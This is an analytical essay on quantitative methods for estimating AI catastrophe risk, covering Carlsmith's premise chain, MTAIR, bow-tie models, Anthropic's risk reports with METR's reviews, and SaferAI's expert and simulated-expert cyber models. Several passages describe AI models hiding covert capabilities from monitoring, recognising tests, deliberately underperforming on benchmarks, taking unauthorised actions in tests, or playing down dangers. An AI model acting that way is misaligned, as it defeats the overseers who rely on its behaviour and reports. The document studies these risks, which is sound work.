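An estimate based on a chain of premises can be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain requires systems that plan and seek power, but people could also lose control gradually to many interacting systems, none of which was trying to take over. If the chain has a 5% chance of occurring and two independent routes outside it have a 3% chance each, the chance of at least one occurring is 10.6%. Carlsmith acknowledged this gap and said he would raise his estimate to account for cases that do not fit all six premises.

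The second is by underrating the later probabilities. Each should be estimated on the assumption that every earlier step has already happened, which is hard to imagine. Suppose there is an even chance that today's methods of oversight will work on much more capable systems. If they work, developers have a 20% chance of deploying a dangerous system, and people have a 10% chance of failing to stop it once it is deployed. If they do not work, the chances are 80% and 70%. The overall chance that a dangerous system is deployed and not stopped is 29%, the average of 2% and 56%. Multiplying the average chance of each step, 50% and 40%, gives only 20%, because it ignores that the deployment of a dangerous system is evidence that the methods do not work. Once such a system has been deployed, the chance of failing to stop it is 58%, not 40%.

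Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance of surviving each stage, Trump's chance of winning was about 2%. His win does not prove the figure wrong, since unlikely events do happen, but Silver later acknowledged that it had not come from a statistical model. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than they first seemed, so their chance of surviving the fifth should be better than 50%.

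Nate Soares, in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), reverses Carlsmith's approach by arguing that many things must go right for humanity to survive. If safety depended on five things, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of safety would be 33% and the chance of catastrophe 67%. The 80% figures seem no less moderate than Carlsmith's, so the choice of which outcome to break into steps can affect the estimate more than any single probability.

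The main argument for a chain is that people can debate each link. A critic who finds 5% far too low has to say which premise deserves a higher number or describe a route that the chain omits. Someone who gives only a total can avoid doing either. Breaking a story into steps also guards against overestimating the risk, since a detailed, vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is. The objection is therefore a good reason to check a chain against a direct estimate and against a chain built the other way round, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how far to raise the result.

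### Networks of arguments

Unlike a chain, a tree or network can include several lines of reasoning. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) uses a fault tree to set out how a self-improving AI system could cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum based the tree's structure on published arguments, marked where people could intervene, and offered it as a foundation for later calculations.

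The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) began with a similar map of the claims on which researchers disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how the project then turned Carlsmith's argument into a model of about 150 linked parts, using a program called Analytica. Users set a probability for each premise with a slider and see how the total probability changes. One illustrative set of inputs gives 0.37%, which the project notes many specialists in AI safety would consider extremely optimistic.

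The model also contains estimates from researchers whom the funder Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. The median of their totals is 9.15%. Some reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown, so the median leaves out those who disagreed most with the method.

MTAIR treats the reviewers' answers as a sample from a wider range of opinion and fits a distribution to them. In that distribution, about 10% of experts would put the chance of catastrophe above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. The distribution describes opinions about a probability, and it would describe uncertainty about the probability itself only if the reviewers were a fair sample of informed people and the truth were equally likely to lie near any reviewer's answer. The MTAIR team doubts that anyone could credibly base a calculation of expected costs and benefits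 on a single pooled number.

Users can also give weight to arguments from outside the chain, such as comparisons with earlier technologies. If the estimate is 9% from the chain and 2% from the outside arguments, and a user gives the chain three times as much weight, the weighted average is about 7%. This makes a user's general scepticism explicit, which is useful because such scepticism seems to explain part of the long-running disagreement between superforecasters and AI specialists. But users have no data for setting the weights, so they cannot use the model to test whether the scepticism is justified.

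The project's members hope that a shared model can help opposing camps discuss particular assumptions instead of quarrelling. They point to a dispute over old oil platforms off California, where modelling helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. That comparison may be too hopeful, because those parties disagreed about physical structures that they could inspect. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament discussed AI for months and barely changed their minds.

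### A bow-tie with numbers

Touzet and colleagues drew a bow-tie diagram of loss of control without numbers on its branches. A preprint posted in June 2026 adds numbers to a diagram of the same type. This diagram has six causes on one side, including systems that improve themselves and people who misuse AI, and six consequences on the other, including the collapse of infrastructure. Most paths have two or three barriers. The causes typically have starting probabilities between 5% and 30%, and the preventive barriers typically have a 30% to 80% chance of failing.

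For each cause, the model multiplies the starting probability by the chances that its barriers fail. It then adds up the six results:

P(loss of control) = Σ (probability of cause × product of its barriers' failure chances)

A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 draws gave a median of 12.8% by 2070, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%. The analysts took every input from earlier surveys, papers, books and reports. One of those sources gives a range of 10% to 80% for loss of control of superintelligent systems, which is far wider than the simulation's range.

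The range is narrow because each draw picks all the inputs independently, so high values for some causes tend to be offset by low values for others. Real errors in these inputs are likely to go in the same direction, because the sources cite each other and share assumptions about how AI will develop. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, setting all six starting probabilities to their lowest values reduced the result to 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest raised it to 17.9%. Both results lie well outside the 90% range. Running more draws would not fix this, because each draw would still treat the inputs as independent.

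The barriers have the same problem. Methods for keeping AI systems to their intended aims and controls on computing power each appear in three of the six paths, but the simulation draws a separate value each time, as if the same barrier could fail in one path and succeed in another. Reviewers found this common-cause problem in the *Reactor Safety Study* in the 1970s.

Adding up causes can overstate the total risk, the opposite of the error that multiplying premises can introduce. The analysts treat the six causes as mutually exclusive, but a system that deceives its developers may also seek power and resist correction. If the six causes each had a 2.1% chance but all described the same failure, the correct total would be 2.1% instead of 12.8%. An analyst who added six more causes with similar probabilities would double the total, even with no new evidence about AI.

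The analysts also report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. Their formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, but they interpret the result as the severity once people have lost control and take it as a sign that later barriers would contain most of the harm. Dividing by 12.8% to find that severity gives more than 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds together six consequences that could happen at once. The figure is therefore not evidence that the harm from a loss of control would be limited.

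A simulation whose inputs are opinions can still show that a person's beliefs about the parts do not fit their belief about the whole, and which inputs deserve more research. In this model, though, the ranking of barriers by effect may reflect how often the analysts drew each one in the diagram more than how well it would work. Better alignment methods change the result by about 10.5% and appear in three places; shutdown mechanisms and international rules change it by 5% to 6% each and appear in two places each; and access controls change it by about 4% and appear in one.

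The simulation cannot show whether 12.8% is about right. The analysts note that the figure agrees with expert surveys, but one would expect that because the inputs come from the same literature. An independent check would need inputs from another kind of evidence, such as measurements of how often monitoring systems catch unwanted behaviour. The writers in Breakthrough Journal similarly ask people to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims of catastrophe.

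### Bands instead of single figures

Some researchers avoid precise totals. SaferAI, which put numbers on nine kinds of cyberattack, has said it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) keeps the nuclear engineers' procedure but uses less exact estimates. An assessor traces how each feature of an AI system could lead to harm in society, and works backwards from serious harms to the features that could cause them. The assessor then assigns each path a likelihood band and a severity band, records the evidence and assumptions behind them, and combines the results in a report card.

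The bands cover orders of magnitude, so an assessor only has to decide whether a chance is nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If a path has a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected deaths are between 0.1 and 10 a year. This hundredfold range is too wide to set an insurance premium, but narrow enough to rank the path below one that would cause at least 1,000 expected deaths a year.

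Tenfold probability bands work better for whole scenarios than for the individual steps within them. All six of Carlsmith's probabilities fall between 10% and 100%, so they would all be in the same band, and multiplying the six bands would give a range from one in a million to certainty. Bands can also hide disagreement. The MTAIR project notes that two experts on AI risk may give 15% and 80% for the same premise. Both estimates would fall in the same band, although one expert thinks the premise is probably false and the other thinks it is probably true.

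Bands remove false precision, but for loss of control, assigning a scenario to a band still depends on judgment, and even a careful assessor can choose the wrong one. The written assumptions are probably the most valuable part of the method, because a later reader can check whether they still hold.

### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

AI developers have begun to make arguments about particular systems instead of forecasts about AI in general. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged that the company's summer 2025 models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August the rating had risen from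 "very low" to "low", and the company gave recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. The report assesses whether a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It examines eight pathways, including poor work on safety research and interference in government decisions.

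Anthropic breaks down the expected harm by the kind of misalignment that would cause it. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do if unchecked, and whether safeguards would stop it.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
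| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

This is a risk model with words in place of numbers. It shows which claims the conclusion depends on, but verbal ratings are hard to combine, and a reader cannot tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the checks on their behaviour without detection. The company has not observed covert misbehaviour and treats this as evidence that there is little of it, which is reasonable only if its monitoring would have detected it. If the first claim is wrong, several of the others are also weaker.

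Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the first claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. A company that is 90% sure of the claim should put the overall risk at about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the claim is false. Strengthening the rest of the argument would hardly change the result.

The case for safeguards also contains a chain of probable steps. For most reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would probably happen where the company monitors, that monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that staff would then probably fix the problem. Steps that are each likely do not by themselves make the conclusion likely. If each of these had a 90% chance given the ones before, all four would succeed only 66% of the time. The objection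 to Carlsmith's chain applies here too, since staff might discover a problem some other way.

Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might hide more than the company believes, recognise tests more often, or gain new abilities suddenly as developers make them larger. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Anthropic also says the Hugging Face incident made it less confident in part of its argument. When it published the report, it had not reviewed the records of AISI's July tests, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions.

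The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. The review might catch errors of reasoning, but it is not independent evidence on whether the company's models can be trusted, because Claude might share their faults.

### What METR concluded

Outside reviewers have usually agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings while doubting parts of the argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. METR agreed partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent, obvious failures but not against a rare catastrophe or slow damage to safety research, which might take months to notice.

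The October review of the August report was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as METR's best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

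The reason for the agreement matters as much as the rating, because a low risk that depends on a system's limited abilities can rise as systems improve. Suppose the chance that a system attempts something catastrophic could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and safeguards fail half the time. If the system is so limited that only 1 in 10,000 attempts that get past the safeguards would succeed, the total risk is at most 0.0025%, and the uncertainty about its aims hardly matters. If a later system would succeed in 1 in 10 such attempts, the total risk could be anywhere from 0.005% to 2.5%. A developer would then need strong evidence about aims or safeguards, the two areas in which Jurkovic and colleagues found the report least convincing.

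METR's review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could not check much of the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even under these terms, an outside review is more informative than the company's word alone, particularly when the reviewers publish criticism this direct.

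METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run in February and March 2026, of the risk of rogue deployments of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Unlike a review of one company's argument, an assessment of several companies in the same period can help show how the risk compares between them and whether a weakness is shared or specific to one company's safeguards.

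Models' limited abilities may not keep the risk low for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access to private data, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI, a risk estimate that relies on the limits of today's models could be out of date before reviewers finish checking it.

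## Putting expert judgment into scenario models

When a scenario model uses expert estimates, the wording of the questions and the way the answers are combined can change the total as much as the answers themselves. SaferAI has described the questions and the rules for combining answers that it used in its cyberattack models, as well as how human experts compared with simulated ones.

### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

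No data directly connect a benchmark score to the chance that, for example, a criminal group gets into a company's network. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses expert judgment to connect them. For each risk factor, experts suppose that a given task is the hardest one an AI can solve, then estimate the chance that a particular attacker with full access to that AI completes a particular step. "Hardest" means that the AI solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at anything harder. The organisers encourage experts to work out what else such an AI could probably do, instead of considering only the skill that the task tests.

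Experts answer the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers form a curve. For example, an expert might give a group a 60% chance of getting in without AI, and 62%, 66%, 74%, 84% and 90% for the five tasks. If a new AI model's ability falls halfway between the second and third tasks, the curve gives a chance of 70%.

Placing a real AI on the curve is harder. Murray and colleagues ranked the software flaws in BountyBench from 1, the easiest, to 47. The best AI agent they knew of had found five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. It had missed the two easiest and found one of the hardest, so no single point on the scale describes it well. The team added the five ranks to get 113, then added ranks from 1 upward for as long as the total stayed below 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, they treated the agent as able to find the 14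 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones.

On BountyBench, counting the solved tasks would have placed the agent at rank 5 instead of 14. The team did use a count for Cybench, where two other rules gave nearly the same result. For BountyBench, the choice of rule could matter a lot if the experts' curve rises steeply between ranks 5 and 14.

The team had not asked its human experts about the task ranked 14th, so it used another task, which the paper ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the team should have used a much easier task, ranked third, under its own rule. The human estimates for late-2025 AI would then apply to a more capable AI than the team intended.

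### Keeping each expert's answers together

Each draw in SaferAI's simulation takes all its values from one expert, because mixing experts' answers can distort the results. Suppose one expert expects 10 criminal groups to make 100 attempts each, or 1,000 in total, and another expects 40 groups to make 400 attempts each, or 16,000. Keeping each expert's numbers together gives an average of 8,500 attempts. If the simulation mixed their answers, the average would be 6,250, and half of the draws would pair one expert's number of groups with the other's number of attempts per group, a combination that neither expert believes in.

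Sampling whole sets of answers preserves the tendency of some experts to give high answers throughout, but not the links between one expert's uncertain estimates. The second expert may think that 400 attempts per group are likely only if AI makes attacks very easy, in which case more groups would form as well. Because the simulation draws the number of groups and the attempts per group separately from that expert's ranges, it understates the chance that both are high.

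### The nine-expert study

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. All nine worked on ransomware attacks on small firms. The risk model had ten factors with five benchmark tasks for each, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates. Following the IDEA protocol, they gave estimates and written reasons in two rounds, with an online workshop run by superforecasters in between. To reduce the work, the team did not ask about steps that attackers completed at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI could raise those success rates by less than a fifth.

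SaferAI estimated that modeling this one scenario takes about $10,000 and eight weeks. That is cheap compared with the losses the risk model describes, so the main constraint is probably a shortage of available people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed much the same. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so people with very different views of AI can still give similar answers. The number of criminal groups has no upper limit, so one expert could expect 12 and another 300.

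Better hacking benchmarks would therefore be of limited help. They measure technical skill, which mostly affects the chance of completing a step, and the experts already roughly agreed about those chances. Evidence on how many people attack and how often, such as the misuse cases that AI companies publish, might do more to narrow the range of estimates for total risk.

The experts' estimates also depended on the benchmark. As tasks became harder, estimates rose more steeply for factors linked to BountyBench than for those linked to Cybench. This may be because BountyBench uses real software flaws, so success on it is better evidence of what an AI could do in an attack. The five BountyBench tasks may also have covered a wider range of difficulty, and the study's data cannot separate the two explanations.

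The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Someone who knows that most colleagues disagree has reason to be less certain. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the average, and 0 would mean no relationship. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some may have been consistently overconfident or underconfident. The check does not measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

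Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one factor, regardless of difficulty. Each of the nine experts supplies one-ninth of the simulation's draws, so a single misread question can noticeably shift the result.

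### Simulated experts

SaferAI simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists. One sample profile in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes someone who tests large companies' defences by attacking them and cares most about what works. For each estimate, the model first analysed the benchmark task and what an AI able to solve it could do. It then proposed a range, checked whether it was being over- or underconfident, considered what the figure would mean in practice, and gave a final answer. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the team used only one round.

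In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and these gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the simulated figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 55% lower, the total would be about one-eleventh of the human estimate. Such gaps would explain why the human experts sometimes expected increases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

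The close match on probabilities is weak evidence that a language model understands cyberattacks as well as a specialist does. Both groups started from the same baseline figures, and a probability that starts at 60% has little room to rise.

The simulated experts also disagreed less than the humans did. All five were the same AI model with different instructions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different careers. The human experts' estimates of total risk had more extreme upper values as AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen the most capable AI in use. The simulated experts' estimates did not show this pattern. For some factors, they expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve the easier ones too.

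In one of SaferAI's checks on the method, the simulated experts' estimates of uplift differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points for pairs of scores that real AI models had achieved on Cybench and BountyBench. This shows that the estimator is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong. An earlier test suggests that the human expert's review of the simulated values can catch errors. The team falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. Errors in quantities would probably be harder to spot, because experts disagree so widely about them.

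Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic problem, that an AI estimator is a product of the technology whose risks it is estimating. In SaferAI's case, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score defined the late-2025 level of AI, so the model was in effect estimating how useful it would be to criminals. If its training had taught it to play down dangerous uses of AI, all its estimates of AI's effect could be too low. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and adjust its answers.

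Nothing suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this. A more ordinary explanation for the low estimates is that the simulated experts doubted that an AI's success at hacking puzzles would carry over to real attacks. But a comparison with humans on one scenario cannot rule out a bias in the other eight. Using models from several developers would help with faults specific to one company's training, but not with faults the models share because they learn from much of the same text.

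The workshop participants cited by Jackson and colleagues still wanted the method tested, because so few human experts are available. They and their co-authors favour combining it with human oversight. Humans could, for example, estimate a random sample of factors in every scenario, so that modellers could correct the rest if the simulated answers were consistently too low. This might also make the results more acceptable to policymakers, who may distrust an AI's estimates even when they are accurate.

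### When steps depend on each other

Suppose an attack has four steps, and an expert thinks an attacker with a new AI has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

But the 50% may reflect doubt about the AI itself. It may be good at this kind of work, giving the attacker a 90% chance at every step, or poor at it, giving a 10% chance at every step. If the two possibilities are equally likely, each step on its own still has a 50% chance. The chance of completing all four is now:

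½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

This is about five times the independent figure, even though the estimate for each step is the same.

SaferAI's models can allow for this, because they use the chance of each step given success at the one before. In the example, success at the first step is strong evidence that the AI is capable, so the chance of completing the second rises to 82%. The chance is 89% for the third step after two successes, and 90% for the fourth after three. Multiplying 50%, 82%, 89% and 90% gives the correct 33%.

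Experts have to make these adjustments in their heads. An expert who considers only the previous step will give 82% for each of the last three steps and reach an overall estimate of 28%, while one who ignores all the earlier steps will reach 6%. Critics of Carlsmith's chain of premises about power-seeking AI worried about the same mistake.

Linking every step to a benchmark score also removes some of the dependence between steps. If the score showed for certain whether the AI was good or poor, the steps in the example would be independent once the modeller knew the score. But real scores leave a lot of doubt about the AI's ability, and that doubt affects many steps at once. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

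The score can also be too low, either because testers do not bring out an AI's full ability or because the AI deliberately performs badly. Every factor in every scenario will then be too low as well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that once modellers include this possibility, it will matter more than the uncertainty in any single factor.

Modellers can represent a shared cause by adding a variable, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. If they cannot identify the cause, they can use a copula, a formula that links uncertain quantities without changing the range of each one. SaferAI left copulas out to keep its models simple. Linking every pair of factors would take a lot of work, because n factors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The ransomware model's ten factors form 45 pairs, so estimating each link at five levels of AI ability would require 225 answers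 from each expert on top of the original 50. One shared variable for the AI's true ability would require far fewer, so it is probably the better place to start.

### Direct or step-by-step estimates

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether experts should estimate separate steps. In an exchange with Jakub Kryś, one of SaferAI's modellers, Roger suggested showing experts a new AI model and everything known about its abilities, then asking how much damage it would do in a year. Roger expected this to be more accurate than multiplying many narrow estimates. Experts could still explain their reasoning, with a rough model if they liked, so that others could check it.

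Roger's main argument is that an expert who estimates the total can allow for anything important, including how attackers and defenders react to each other. Suppose an attempted attack costs $60,000 and a successful one earns the attacker $1 million. At a 5% success rate, the average attempt brings in $50,000, for a loss of $10,000. If AI raises the success rate to 10%, the average attempt brings in $100,000, for a profit of $40,000. An attack that almost nobody tried could then become common, although the success rate has only doubled. Defenders would probably respond by spending more on security. If that pushed the success rate back to 5%, the attacks would lose money again and most of the increase in attacks would disappear.

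SaferAI's experts estimate the number of attackers separately for each level of AI, so they can allow for the effect of profits, but only if they correctly guess what the other factors imply. The risk model does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, and it keeps defences fixed. Roger listed other effects that could greatly change the total. Attackers may run out of easy targets, governments may step in once losses become very large, and defenders may use AI to find flaws in their own software but struggle to install the fixes in time.

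Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. Even then, they often disagreed about what a question meant. With a broad question, each expert may imagine different attackers and targets, so their answers could vary widely because they are picturing different events. The survey of 24 AI risks probably had this problem, because some respondents may have counted ordinary cybercrime losses as a catastrophe. Separate estimates for each step also show which ones contribute most to the risk. Defenders need to know this when deciding where to spend money.

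Kryś also favoured narrow questions because experts agree on them more easily. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. Using only their narrow answers hides that disagreement, since the organisers decide how to combine the steps. Kryś accepted that letting experts interpret a broad question in their own ways might help, as their different assumptions would average out, but said SaferAI had not tested this.

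The evidence on breaking questions down is limited. Kryś cited a textbook on expert elicitation, *Uncertain Judgements*, which refers to three studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 in which estimates improved when researchers divided a question into parts. Kryś acknowledged that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of model. He was also unsure whether the gain in accuracy at each step would remain once the steps were combined.

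*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives reasons why splitting a step into finer parts might not improve an estimate. An expert may know roughly how often state hackers get into the networks they target without knowing how they do it. A single estimate of that chance includes methods that a modeller would not think to list. If the modeller estimates each method separately, those methods are left out, and experts may picture different versions of the ones listed, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack. The team therefore avoids splitting a step when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers manage it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were also sceptical of very detailed models, because extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

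GovAI's study of computer worms used both approaches, but the results are hard to compare because its risk model produced an estimate of the rise in expected damage, while the direct question was about the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage. A better test would be to have the same experts estimate the same quantity both ways. If an expert's direct estimate is $500 million a year but their estimates for the steps multiply to $100 million, either the steps leave out something important or the direct estimate covers more kinds of attack. Kryś said SaferAI would like to use direct estimates to calibrate its detailed models, but had lacked the experts' time and the money to pay them.

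### A network built around a threshold

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Krystal Jackson and five colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a Bayesian network to help decide whether AI has pushed cyber risk past an intolerable level. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, and differ from this one mainly in what they include and what they are meant to estimate.

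| | SaferAI's scenario models | The Berkeley network |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much damage does this type of attack do each year? | Has the risk crossed a threshold? |
| Result | A range of expected yearly losses | A probability for each level of risk, up to "intolerable" |
| Defences | Fixed | Separate variables |
| New evidence | A new benchmark score selects different estimates | Evidence about any variable can update the others |
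| Stage of development | Nine models with numbers | A proposal with example variables |

The Berkeley team's sample threshold is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can no longer keep up, or when threats shift rapidly or dramatically. The team divides this threshold into six areas, including finding software flaws, stealing login details and social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker). Its worked example, phishing, has variables such as how believable the messages are, how skilled the attacker is, what share of messages the defences detect, and how quickly defenders adapt. Each variable has a few possible states.

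Including defences in a scenario model can greatly change its estimate of harm. In one experiment cited in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages that AI had tailored to them. Messages written by human experts did equally well, while 12% of people clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without wrongly flagging any genuine ones. If a filter that good screened 100 of the tailored messages, about three would get through, producing one or two clicks instead of 54. Attackers would look for ways around the filter, so the model needs a separate variable for how quickly defenders adapt.

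The network would also combine expert judgment with new data. Analysts can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of observed cases. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 20% and the analysts give this estimate the weight of 10 cases, so it counts as 2 successes in 10. If attackers then succeed in 16 of 40 recorded attempts, the updated estimate is 18 in 50, or 36%. The result will be too high if the records leave out failed attempts, as records of cyberattacks often do.

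Analysts could also use the network to reason backward from an outcome to its causes. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that AI has made phishing much more convincing and an independent 20% chance that companies' filters have got worse. A sharp rise in break-ins has an 80% chance of happening if either or both are true and a 10% chance otherwise. If break-ins do rise sharply, the probability that phishing has become more convincing goes from 30% to 59%. If the analysts then learn that the filters have got worse, that probability falls back to 30%, because worse filters are enough to explain the rise. Analysts cannot use SaferAI's networks for every question of this kind, because Murray and colleagues designed them to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds and did not estimate all the probabilities needed to reason backward between steps.

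A full network of this sort needs many probabilities. If a variable depends on five others that have three states each, its table needs 243 rows (3⁵), one for each combination of those states. If the variable has four states, experts must supply three probabilities for each row, and the fourth follows because the four add up to 100%. That makes 729 probabilities for one variable, and adding a sixth influence with three states would triple the number to 2,187. The nine experts in SaferAI's study needed weeks to make about 50 estimates each.

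A formula can sometimes replace the table. If any of ten yes-or-no causes can produce an effect, a full table has 1,024 rows, but an OR rule needs only ten numbers, each the chance that one cause produces the effect by itself. The rule assumes that the causes act independently, so it brings back the dependence problem. Modellers often add an eleventh number for unlisted causes. SaferAI set this number to zero for simplicity, which makes the results too low wherever attackers have other ways to succeed.

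The network also doesn't solve Roger's problem of attackers and defenders reacting to each other. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so attacks can influence defences or defences can influence attacks, but not both. Modellers can get around this by giving each variable a separate copy for each period, so that attacks in one quarter affect defences in the next, which affect attacks in the quarter after that. Twenty variables over four quarters would become 80. Modellers could use the same tables for every quarter if the relationships between variables stayed the same, but with AI improving so quickly, they may not. Jackson and colleagues also mention a simulation in which many artificial attackers and defenders respond to each other. It would need rules for how each side behaves, and with so little data on attackers' decisions, modellers would have to base many of those rules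 on expert judgment too.

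## Testing estimates of events that have not happened

Analysts can test a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but they have no such records for epidemics caused with the help of AI or for a catastrophic loss of control. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a catastrophe model is accurate until catastrophes happen, and the model is meant to help prevent them. Even a long wait might not show which estimate is right, because a few years without a catastrophe are almost as likely under a small yearly risk as under a much smaller one. Modellers therefore test individual parts of a model, or check whether its parts are consistent with each other.

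### Forecasting a trial before its results

The best test so far used the Active Site trial, which compared laboratory beginners with and without AI. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the beginners in each group would complete all three core tasks. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

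| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Even the superforecasters overestimated the success rate of the group with AI. If their forecast of 16% were correct, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be below 1%.

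A modeller estimating uplift needs the ratio of the two groups' success rates more than the rates themselves. The virologists' medians imply the ratio closest to the result, but the trial was too small to rule out any of the ratios in the table. It shows that forecasters overestimated what beginners could do, but is much weaker evidence that they overestimated how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes would have raised the AI group's rate to 7.8%, above the other group's.

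The differences between the groups of forecasters are also uncertain. None of the comparisons Parry and colleagues report was statistically significant, although the groups ranked in the same order in more than three-quarters of their resampled data. If the only result is low, forecasters who tend to give low numbers will score well. That tendency made superforecasters less accurate on AI progress in the 2022 tournament, so one trial is a poor reason to prefer their forecasts on biology.

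### From laboratory success to epidemic risk

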